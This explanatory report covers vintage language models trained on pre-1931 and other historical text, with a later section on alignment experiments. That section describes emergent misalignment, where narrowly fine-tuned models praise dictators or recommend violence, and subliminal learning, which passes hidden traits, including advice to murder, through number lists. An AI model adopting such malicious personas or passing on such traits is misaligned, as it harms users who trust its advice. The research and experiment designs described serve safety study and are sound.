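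Polay and colleagues also ask why the team did not train talkie to avoid such answers, as developers commonly do with models trained on the web. The team said this would mean putting "their thumb on the scale". Polay and colleagues reply that choosing the training text had already done so. The chat training strengthens their case, because Claude's ratings had influenced talkie's answers before anyone considered filtering them.

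Still, there is a good reason not to train the prejudice out. A historian studying how writers defended segregation needs a model that can reproduce their arguments, not one that refuses or gives a modern opinion. This reason applies mainly to the base model, which few casual visitors will run. On the chat page, the better notice that Polay and colleagues suggest would take almost no effort to add and would leave the answers unchanged.

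### Toy or forecasting tool?

Polay and colleagues also accuse the team of presenting talkie as a forecasting tool but giving the public something closer to a toy. They found no proof that it can predict anything, and no instructions for using it to make predictions. The chat page invites people to ask a supposed resident of 1930 about Hitler, and Reddit users did so repeatedly.

They are right that the published results do not show forecasting skill, but they overstate what the team claimed. Levine and colleagues call their test of later events "an early attempt" and say they still need better tests. Outsiders can also measure the probabilities the base model assigns to events, as Luo and colleagues did a month before the article appeared. This takes programming skill and a powerful graphics card, so the objection holds for most historians, who in practice have only the chat page.

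Polay and colleagues end their article with the fear that a more capable successor to talkie would attract investors and gamblers, whatever its makers intended. Their example is from the night before the United States struck Iran in February 2026, when hundreds of bets on the website Polymarket correctly predicted the attack. The example is a poor fit because those bets raised suspicions of inside information, which a model trained on published text would not have. But a method that improved forecasts of the 1940s could also be used in a model trained on current news. The release report does not discuss this possibility.

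Polay and colleagues want the team to release the training data, which Willison had also hoped for, though for different reasons. The closest thing to a reply is Levine's promise in April to share the data, or at least scripts to reproduce it. The scripts would let outsiders rebuild the corpus if the libraries' files stayed available. Historians could then count how many of its newspapers had Black or women editors, and find out which texts influenced an answer such as the one about the professor.

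## Larger and newer models of old text since June 2026

When Levine and colleagues released talkie in April 2026, they wrote that they were training a model on the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they expected to be enough for a model on the level of GPT-3.5, similar in ability to the original ChatGPT.

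A search on 6 December 2026 found no larger talkie, although it could have missed a limited release. In mid-September the project's website still described the GPT-3-level model as forthcoming. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a September paper on using vintage models to study the human mind, lists the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of its kind.

### The step from talkie to GPT-3

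GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 15 times as much compute as training talkie. Nearly all of the difference comes from GPT-3's larger number of parameters, since it was trained on only about 15% more text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
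|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13.3 billion | 260 billion | 20 | 2.1 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3's compute, divided by the Chinchilla rule | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 | 3.2 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 is older than the Chinchilla rule and has far more parameters than the rule recommends for its amount of text. The last row shows how a developer would now use the same compute. Training a model with *N* parameters on 20*N* tokens takes 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², operations. Setting this equal to GPT-3's compute gives about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The corpus the team hopes to collect would therefore be about the right size for a model trained with GPT-3's compute.

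The team has not announced the size of its next model, so the factor of 15 is only a rough guide. A better balance between parameters and text should let a model match GPT-3 with less compute, but poor transcription increases the compute needed. If the 68% learning efficiency of cleaned OCR means a model needs about 1.5 times the compute, the factor would rise from 15 to about 22.

### What happens when the old text runs out

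Luo and colleagues call historical text "finite and non-renewable". People write more modern text every year, but the amount written before a past date is fixed. Developers can still gain usable historical text as libraries scan more surviving works and as another year's works enter the American public domain each January. Beyond that, they have to use the same text more than once.

Kocur measured the benefit of a second pass while training three models on old Polish text. All three went through the same 6.7 billion tokens twice, and Kocur saved a copy of each after the first pass. The table gives the average penalty per token on documents held out of training. The penalty is in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of base 2, so one nat is about 1.44 bits.

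| Parameters | After one pass | After two passes | Time for both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 million | 3.194 | 3.101 | 18.4 hours |
| 107 million | 3.009 | 2.905 | 33.7 hours |
| 349 million | 2.792 | 2.673 | 92.6 hours |

The second pass lowered the penalty by 0.09 to 0.12 nats. Moving to the next larger model lowered it by 0.20 or 0.23 nats, about twice as much. For the largest model, the second pass raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 13%, and moving up from the middle model raised it by 26%.

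About half of the gain from the second pass came in the last tenth of training, when the program made smaller and smaller changes to the parameters. A one-pass run would normally end the same way, so the repetition itself helped even less. The middle model after one pass, which took about 17 hours, also did better than the smallest model after two.

These results favour a larger model over more repetition, but only if there is enough text to train the larger model. Kocur's largest model had 19 unique tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla rule of about 20. A 51-billion-parameter model trained on talkie's 260 billion tokens would have only five per parameter, and would need about four passes through the text to reach a trillion tokens. Kocur didn't test any model near that size or use more than two passes.

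Repetition also makes memorisation more likely. The gap between loss on training text and loss on unseen text was 0.025 nats for Kocur's smallest model and 0.067 nats for the largest. This is an added risk for a vintage model, because it is more likely to memorise a misdated page that appears four times in training than one that appears once.

Better transcription would improve the corpus without adding pages. Kocur's work suggests that the greatest losses may come from page layout. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand, and in the 11 that made sense, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. Kocur could not repair the other nine. In some, the OCR had mixed lines from neighbouring columns, and in others a sentence broke off and a different one began. The sample is small, and Kocur worked from context without images of the pages. But if newspapers in English have the same problem,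 a new OCR system could help talkie's successors more by following the columns correctly than by misreading fewer letters.

Adding other languages would enlarge talkie's corpus, but the supply of text in each is limited. The Internet Archive lists about 358,000 Polish items from 1800 to 1918. Kocur's corpus, which consists of the items that passed some basic checks, has 6.7 billion tokens, less than 3% of talkie's. French and German would add much more. If English makes up about half of all old text, as it does in Harvard's collection, adding every other language would bring talkie's corpus to roughly 520 billion tokens. The team would still need new English collections to pass a trillion.

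### TypewriterLM

Luo and colleagues described TypewriterLM in a June 2026 paper. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and a training corpus of 54 billion tokens, much smaller than talkie's. The corpus runs from 1700, the conventional start of Late Modern English, to 1913, the year before the First World War began.

Nearly 98% of the text comes from Harvard's books. The British Library's books supply most of the rest, along with parliamentary debates, papers of the Royal Society and trial records from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Unlike talkie's corpus, this one has no newspaper collection. Luo and colleagues built the model's 32,000-token vocabulary from the same corpus, because a vocabulary made from web text would include modern words.

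The corpus has about 7.5 tokens per model parameter. Luo and colleagues trained on it 2.59 times, or about 140 billion tokens in total, which raised the ratio to 19 counting repeats. By the usual estimate, this took about 30% of talkie's compute.

On ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, which was not significantly different from the 28.2% scored by GPT-2 XL, a model with about a fifth as many parameters. Luo and colleagues conclude that a model trained on limited historical text can still understand language reasonably well.

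TypewriterLM scored well below talkie, but talkie is larger and was trained on more varied text, so the gap does not show how much repeating the training text lowered TypewriterLM's score. talkie's corpus is big enough to test this directly. A developer could train one model on 140 billion different tokens from it and an identical model on 54 billion of those tokens, repeated 2.59 times.

Luo and colleagues also tried using TypewriterLM to study the history of language. They gave a chat version of the model words whose meanings had changed during industrialisation, and found that it could produce both the older and the industrial senses. They describe this work as preliminary.

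### Wieszcz-XIX, a Polish model

Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, published the Polish models under the name Wieszcz-XIX. Their corpus contains about 3.1 billion words from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and magazines. Four fifths of the text comes from the digital collection of the Jagiellonian Library in Kraków, so the training data depends heavily on what that library chose to collect and scan.

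To remove later text, Kocur searched for words and phrases that should not appear before 1919. "Hitler" was in 331 documents before the cleaning and in none afterwards. A simple search for late dates would have removed many genuine documents. For example, an encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the OCR had misread 1289, and a report from 1908 described a loan with repayments until 1968.

Some later text remained, mainly translations by people who lived past 1918. Kocur found that it made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, not counting any the checks missed. The same shares of talkie's corpus would be about 100 million to a billion tokens.

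Kocur's cutoff test compares how well vintage and modern models predict 14 period terms and 14 later terms. The figures are in bits per byte.

| Model | Period terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX, 349 million parameters | 0.89 | 3.95 |
| Bielik, 1.6 billion parameters | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| papuGaPT2, 124 million parameters | 1.50 | 1.22 |

A model that was just weaker should have done worse on both sets, so the result is good evidence that the cutoff affected what Wieszcz-XIX learned.

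Kocur had removed documents containing some of the later terms, which could have affected the result. To check, Kocur repeated the test with 14 modern words that had not been used in the cleaning, including the Polish terms for penicillin, radar and supermarket. The result was almost the same, at 4.00 bits per byte.

Scores for single terms varied widely. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte, because all of its words were common in 1900, while NKWD, the abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17. So a low score for a phrase made of ordinary words is not a sign of leakage.

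The model also completed sentences about events after 1918, usually with something similar from its own period. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It placed Poland's entry into the European Union in 1669, as if this were a union of royal houses. talkie made a similar mistake when it said that someone generated an SVG in 1860. A model can therefore answer fluently about a later event it has never encountered.

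### Lüshi-1840, a Chinese model

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to build a model from open collections of classical Chinese books, with a cutoff at the start of the First Opium War. These collections often give only a title and perhaps a dynasty, whereas English library books usually have a catalogue date, even if it is sometimes wrong.

Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This led to serious errors, such as assigning the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The corpus had very little text from after 1644, when the Qing dynasty took power in Beijing, but it did include some from the twentieth century.

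The problem showed up in the output of the model trained on this corpus. Liu gave the model a list of Qing emperors' reign names that ended with the reign current in 1840. The model ranked the first character of the next reign's name as the most likely to follow, even though that reign began in 1851.

For the new corpus, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 date 9,643 books from their titles, categories, lengths and first 160 characters. Claude supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the corpus. Liu then used fixed rules to remove books and paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or modern scholars. This left 12,262 books with 1.28 billion characters. After training on them about 4.8 times in 21 hours on one graphics processor, the 983-million-parameter Lüshi-1840 ranked the telltale character 203rd.

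Liu also searched the cleaned corpus for signs of later text that the rules had not covered. At least four books appeared to date from after 1840, and one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Liu's cutoff test reduces the effect of modern subjects and wording, which complicates the talkie team's surprisingness test. Liu used a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that covers 1645 to 1911 year by year in a similar official style. To allow for passages that any model would find difficult, Liu divided Lüshi-1840's score by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B:

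relative surprisingness = bits per character for Lüshi-1840 / bits per character for Qwen2.5-7B

The result was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, a rise by a factor of 1.38. When Liu replaced Lüshi-1840 with four other modern models, the factor was between 0.99 and 1.01.

Liu then trained smaller models to find out what caused the rise. Adding later court records and some other books, which increased the training text by 2.7%, cut the factor from 1.33 to 1.16. The scores of the models with and without this text began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

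The test therefore measures how well the training text covers each year, and good coverage can end before the official cutoff. Court historians did not finish the chronicle for 1821 to 1850 until 1856, so a corpus that ends in 1840 has little of the official record for its last two decades. Liu concludes that the model's real boundary is closer to 1820. talkie's coverage of the late 1920s is probably thin for the same reason.

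The talkie team could use the same control by dividing talkie's surprisingness for each event by that of the modern twin. Any remaining rise would be less likely to come from the difficulty of the descriptions, but it would not prove that the training data contained no text from after the cutoff. A model whose training collection included the Qing history itself still showed a rise of 1.09, and none of Liu's tests on the finished Lüshi-1840 revealed the later material that the search of the corpus had found.

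### Eighty dollars, and a cutoff around 2010

Small vintage models have become cheap to train. Kocur trained all three Polish models on one rented graphics card for about $104 in total. Constantin spent about $80 on a 340-million-parameter English model with a cutoff of 1900, after preparing the text on a home computer. Constantin worked on the project every day for about three months, and preparing the text took the most time. Constantin could date only 5,300 of Project Gutenberg's books with certainty.

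A later cutoff would avoid much of this work. Owain Evans has proposed models trained only on text from before about 2010. They would have learned programming but would know nothing of modern language models, since the first GPT appeared in 2018. Much of the text from the years leading up to 2010 was digital from the start, so it needs no OCR and often carries a date. Evans said in his talk that most of the best material from recent decades survives, including scientific papers and encyclopedias, while casual conversation is scarcer.

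One possible source of conversational text, discussed on talkie's Hugging Face page, is a collection of Usenet posts from 1980 to 2013. Usenet was an early network of discussion groups. A developer would have to remove the posts from the last few years. Copyright would also be a much greater problem than it was for talkie, because most writing from these decades is still protected.

ChronoGPT, one of the series of yearly models made for finance, includes a version for 2010. But the largest model in any of these series has 4 billion parameters, according to Luo and colleagues, less than a third as many as talkie. A larger model with a 2010 cutoff could attempt inventions that talkie can't. Evans's talk lists ideas that a vintage model might try to reinvent, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. A 2010 model's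 training text would cover neural networks, and the model could write programs to test its proposals, whereas talkie would first have to derive the idea of a computer.

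## Alignment and interpretability experiments on talkie, autumn 2026

Chatbots trained on the web have learned from a lot of writing about AI, including stories in which machines turn on people and research papers about models that deceive their users. If one of them behaves badly after unusual training, it may be imitating that writing, or the training may have changed it in a way that would affect any language model. talkie can help separate these explanations because nearly all its training text predates electronic computers. If talkie shows the same behaviour, writing about modern AI can't be necessary to produce it.

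talkie's text probably does include some fiction about artificial beings that rebel. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots killing almost everyone, appeared in English in 1923. But neither is about a machine that answers people's questions.

The release report listed this kind of research among the project's aims. Levine and colleagues hoped that comparing models trained on different sources would improve understanding of the models' "personas, behaviors, and dispositions".

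### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow task to unrelated ones. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for code with code that had a security flaw, and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers praised dictators or recommended violence.

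The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this, since the same kind of training had almost no such effect when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on the kind of character who would write the answer. A teacher might supply flawed code on request, but only a careless or malicious programmer would give it without warning to someone who trusted them.

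*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence for this explanation. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened patterns associated with misaligned characters, and one "toxic persona" pattern influenced the model's behaviour most. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model that sometimes identified with a "bad boy persona" before it misbehaved.

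A simplified calculation shows how a few bad answers could have such a broad effect. Suppose a model's answers come from a mixture of two characters, an honest adviser with a weight of 99% and a malicious one with a weight of 1%. By Bayes' rule, each answer in the training data changes the odds of the malicious adviser as follows:

new odds = old odds × p(answer | malicious) / p(answer | honest)

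If a harmful answer is 20 times as probable from the malicious adviser, one example raises that adviser's weight from 1% to about 17%, and a second raises it to about 80%. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters gradually instead of applying this rule, but it also pushes the model towards whichever character best predicts the examples. The malicious adviser would also give harmful answers about marriage or politics, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

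The characters probably come from the original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of these patterns. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts, many of them not necessarily about AI. Strengthening individual patterns made otherwise aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. English books from before 1931 contain many villains, such as Iago and Dracula, so if this explanation is right, talkie can become misaligned too.

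### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output in the wrong format, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning. Lists from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls did not have this effect.

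The same method can transmit misalignment. The title of Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, comes from a student model's advice to a user who was tired of her husband. The student's training data contained no references to violence.

The effect normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. A short derivation shows why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ_T when it acquires a liking for owls. On the number lists, its outputs change by about JΔ_T, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each parameter. A student trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's will take this step:

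Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

Here η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher, we can multiply the two changes together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the training data is about. If the student started from different parameters, its J would be different and the guarantee would no longer hold. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. It covers only one small step and does not guarantee that a particular trait will transfer, but it doesn't depend on the web or even on language. They also produced the effect in a small image network, which learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any pictures of digits.

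An experiment from November 2026 used no teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned models on lists of random numbers between 0 and 999. They estimated whether learning to predict each number in the lists would push the model towards naming a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then trained the original model again but ignored its errors on numbers that they estimated would push it away from that animal. The new model was more likely to choose the elephant.

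The numbers that worked best differed between models, even when the models were trained by the same recipe and differed only in their random starting values or the order of their training data. If the link between a number and elephants came from something people had written, models trained on the same text should mostly share it. The variation therefore suggests that the links are largely accidents of each model's training, though Long and Paulo describe their results as preliminary and don't know why the method works.

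### What Levine and Africa found

In October 2026, Nick Levine and David Africa reported that they had reproduced both effects in talkie. Emergent misalignment required fine-tuning data suited to the pre-1931 period. A search in early December 2026 found no detailed write-up giving their datasets, misalignment rates, controls or the version of talkie they used, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

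The need for suitable data makes sense if emergent misalignment depends on recognising a harmful character. Because talkie cannot distinguish secure Python code from insecure code, both advisers in the calculation above would be equally likely to write the flawed program. The ratio would be 1, so the odds would not change however many examples the model learned from.

Medical advice would be more suitable, but only if a reader in 1930 would have recognised it as bad. Advice to stop taking antibiotics too early would be unsuitable because doctors did not yet prescribe them. Anyone who knew how cholera spreads would recognise that advice to drink from a well beside a cesspool was harmful, but the example might still be ambiguous for talkie because some of its training text predates that discovery. A researcher could check this by comparing the probability the base model assigns to the advice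 after "The honest physician replied" and after "The poisoner replied".

The unsuitable data may have failed only because talkie learned little from examples full of unfamiliar words. Testing whether talkie gave the same kind of bad answer to new questions on the same subject would show whether it had learned the narrow task. If it had, but its other answers stayed normal, that would be much better evidence that the meaning of the examples matters.

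Vetter and colleagues asked whether ordinary human writing was enough to cause emergent misalignment. They concluded that relevant subject matter alone was not enough, and that the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of language models, also played an important part. A collection of old villains' speeches might therefore affect talkie less than bad advice written as questions and answers.

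### Do these effects depend on web text?

The subliminal learning result on talkie was mostly expected, because the mathematical argument and the image network had already shown that the effect doesn't require web text. The emergent misalignment result is more informative. Every earlier demonstration used a modern model, which could plausibly have been imitating stories about evil AI. If talkie becomes broadly misaligned after narrow training, villains from older books must be enough to produce the effect.

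Writing about AI can still affect modern models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which Africa wrote with Cam Tice and others, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. More text about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later chat training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

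OpenAI found less lasting effects in a different model. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding the same kind of documents in midtraining, a stage between the original training and post-training. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI. OpenAI calls these early negative results.

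Both studies changed what a model had learned about AI specifically, whereas fine-tuning for emergent misalignment can draw on any malicious character the model has learned to imitate. A modern model may therefore become misaligned in more than one way. Experiments on talkie can show that one of these ways doesn't require training text about AI, but not how often it occurs in modern models.

The original researchers fine-tuned a modern base model on code and changed only the names of the two speakers. Their result suggests that associations with AI assistants could still increase the effect.

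| Names of the speakers | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| User and Assistant | 2.6% | 58.2% |
| User_1 and User_2 | 1.6% | 5.6% |

"Assistant" often labels an AI's side of a conversation in recent web text, while in talkie's training text the word is more likely to mean someone who works in a shop or a laboratory. If the names had a large effect on the modern twin but not on talkie, text about AI assistants would be a likely cause. If they had a large effect on both, the cause might be simpler, such as "Assistant" being easier than "User_2" for a model to associate with a particular sort of person.

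### Controls for Claude's influence

The chat version of talkie is not a clean test of whether modern ideas about AI are necessary, because Claude was involved in its chat training. It may have learned from Claude how a helpful assistant behaves, and therefore what the opposite looks like. Claude probably did not pass on hidden traits through subliminal learning, because the two models do not share a base model, but talkie could still have learned from the visible content of their conversations.

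The cleanest test would fine-tune the base models directly on the same questions and answers. The result in the table shows that emergent misalignment doesn't require chat training. Using the base models would also make the comparison with the twin fairer, because the team released no chat version of the twin.

| Model fine-tuned on harmful answers | What a clear rise in misalignment would show |
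|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | emergent misalignment can occur in a model trained mostly on old text |
| talkie, base model | Claude's feedback is not necessary |
| modern twin, base model | the same data also works on a model trained on web text, and the effect can be compared in size |

Each model would also need fine-tuning on harmless answers to the same questions. This matters especially for talkie because many of its ordinary answers would count as misaligned by modern standards. One question in the original test asks for thoughts on gender roles, and talkie had called women intellectually inferior to men without any harmful fine-tuning.

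If a judge rated 17% of talkie's answers as misaligned after harmless fine-tuning and 30% after harmful fine-tuning, the effect would be 13 percentage points. Reporting only the 30% would make the effect look more than twice as large. With 400 answers from each model, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points, so a rise smaller than that could easily be chance. The judge should look for an intention to harm the user, since otherwise it might count a shift towards older social views as malice.

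Temporal leakage is a smaller concern here than in tests of forecasting or invention. Misdated documents from the 1930s or 1940s could contain information about Hitler, a convincing model for a villain, but not about chatbots. For subliminal learning, the most useful control would be to have talkie write the number lists and train the modern twin on them. If the twin acquired the preference as readily as another copy of talkie, the lists probably contained an ordinary clue that the filter had missed. If only the copy of talkie acquired it, the result would fit the usual explanation. Long and Paulo found that their method worked best on models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token, so a weak result in talkie could also come from how it splits numbers.

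### Would a stronger model give clearer results?

Owain Evans expects stronger models to give cleaner results. This is plausible, partly because a model needs some skill to behave badly in a recognisable way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans says a modern model is "quite smart and can realise evil in many sophisticated ways". A weaker model's answers may be too confused to classify. In the original experiments, the researchers used GPT-4o to judge the answers and excluded incoherent ones from most of the analysis. This could skew the results if harmful fine-tuning also makes a model less coherent, because the remaining answers may come disproportionately from questions that the model finds easy.

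But small models can show the effect too. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* demonstrated it in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of talkie's size. After fine-tuning on three new datasets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice, small models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with earlier figures of 6% and 69%. Better fine-tuning data can therefore make the results much clearer without a larger model.

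These small models had learned from modern text, and often from far more text than talkie had, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to what talkie can do. Still, the results suggest that researchers should improve the period dataset before waiting for a larger vintage model. With the 2010-cutoff model Evans has proposed, they could use the original insecure code.

### Changing one neuron at a time

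Benjamin Breen, the historian behind Res Obscura, asked talkie's chat version "Who are you?" while changing the influence of one artificial neuron at a time. Breen's site, *Talkie Persona Library*, collects the replies and lets visitors search them by layer, neuron and strangeness. It builds on a similar library that Joshua Fonseca Rivera made for a Qwen model.

talkie has 40 layers, each with 13,696 neurons of the kind that Breen studies. As the model processes a token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Every neuron has its own fixed pattern of additions. Breen adds or subtracts an extra amount of that pattern:

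h ← h + c·w, where c = ±α·r / ‖w‖

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer, w is the neuron's pattern, and r is the typical length of h at that layer when talkie receives the question without any changes. Dividing by ‖w‖, the length of w, makes the push the same size for every neuron. The plus sign turns the neuron up, the minus sign turns it down, and α controls the strength.

Breen starts with α at 1.25 and, if the reply is incoherent, tries 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5. GPT-6 Luna, a modern model, rates the coherence, and Breen keeps the first reply that reaches a set score. In these tests talkie always chooses the most probable next token, so differences between replies don't come from random word choices.

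Turning up neuron 1,287 in layer 38 makes talkie identify itself as a water-hen. When Breen turns down neuron 10,423 in layer 17, it identifies itself as a departed spirit, and adjusting a neuron in layer 28 produces the "Mayor of Vanity". Vanity is a town in John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, an allegory published in many editions before 1931, so that reply may derive from the book or its imitators. In other replies, talkie identifies itself as an Egyptian cleanser of sins and as Rebellion personified.

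These characters are much stranger than the lawyers and authors that talkie usually claims to be, but they don't show that it has a neuron for water-hens, because the pushes are very large. At a strength of 1.25, the added vector is longer than the typical residual stream vector. If the two are at right angles, as one would roughly expect of unrelated vectors with this many dimensions, the push turns the stream by about 51 degrees. Even a strength of 0.5 turns it by about 27 degrees. Breen warns that strong pushes can produce behaviour outside the range in which the neurons naturally operate.

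Breen compares the replies with those of an unchanged talkie, which shows that the push had some effect. Another control would be to add random patterns of the same length that don't belong to any neuron. If these produced water-hens and departed spirits just as often, the strange characters would be a general result of disturbing the model.

The selection of examples also makes the neurons seem more remarkable than they may be. Breen began with a random sample of 400 neurons, ten from each layer, and turned each one up and down. This covers less than 0.1% of the 547,840 neurons. Later searches concentrated on layers that had already looked promising. The largest tested 5,984 more changes to single neurons and ran 1,668 trials with pairs. From these, the AI coding tool Codex picked 42 replies, about one in 180, for being surprising, specific and readable. If 1% of arbitrary disturbances produced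 a good strange character, a search of this size would find about 75.

The gallery therefore can't show how common such characters are, or whether they are more common in later layers. The original random sample is better for estimating this, and Breen has kept the unselected replies for anyone who wants to count them. But the ratings come from modern models, and no human reviewers have independently checked the labels. The strangeness score also doesn't measure how well a reply fits the period. Breen describes a surprising reply as a lead for further study, and tested some of the selected neurons with two other prompts to see whether the same character appeared again.

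The water-hen may have a simple explanation. Breen numbers the layers from zero, so layer 38 is the second to last, and talkie has very little processing left to do after the push. The neuron might only make a word such as "water" more probable, after which talkie would continue the sentence as it would any other. One test would be to have an unchanged talkie continue from the words "I am a water-hen". If the rest of the reply were much the same, the neuron would have supplied only a word rather than a whole character.
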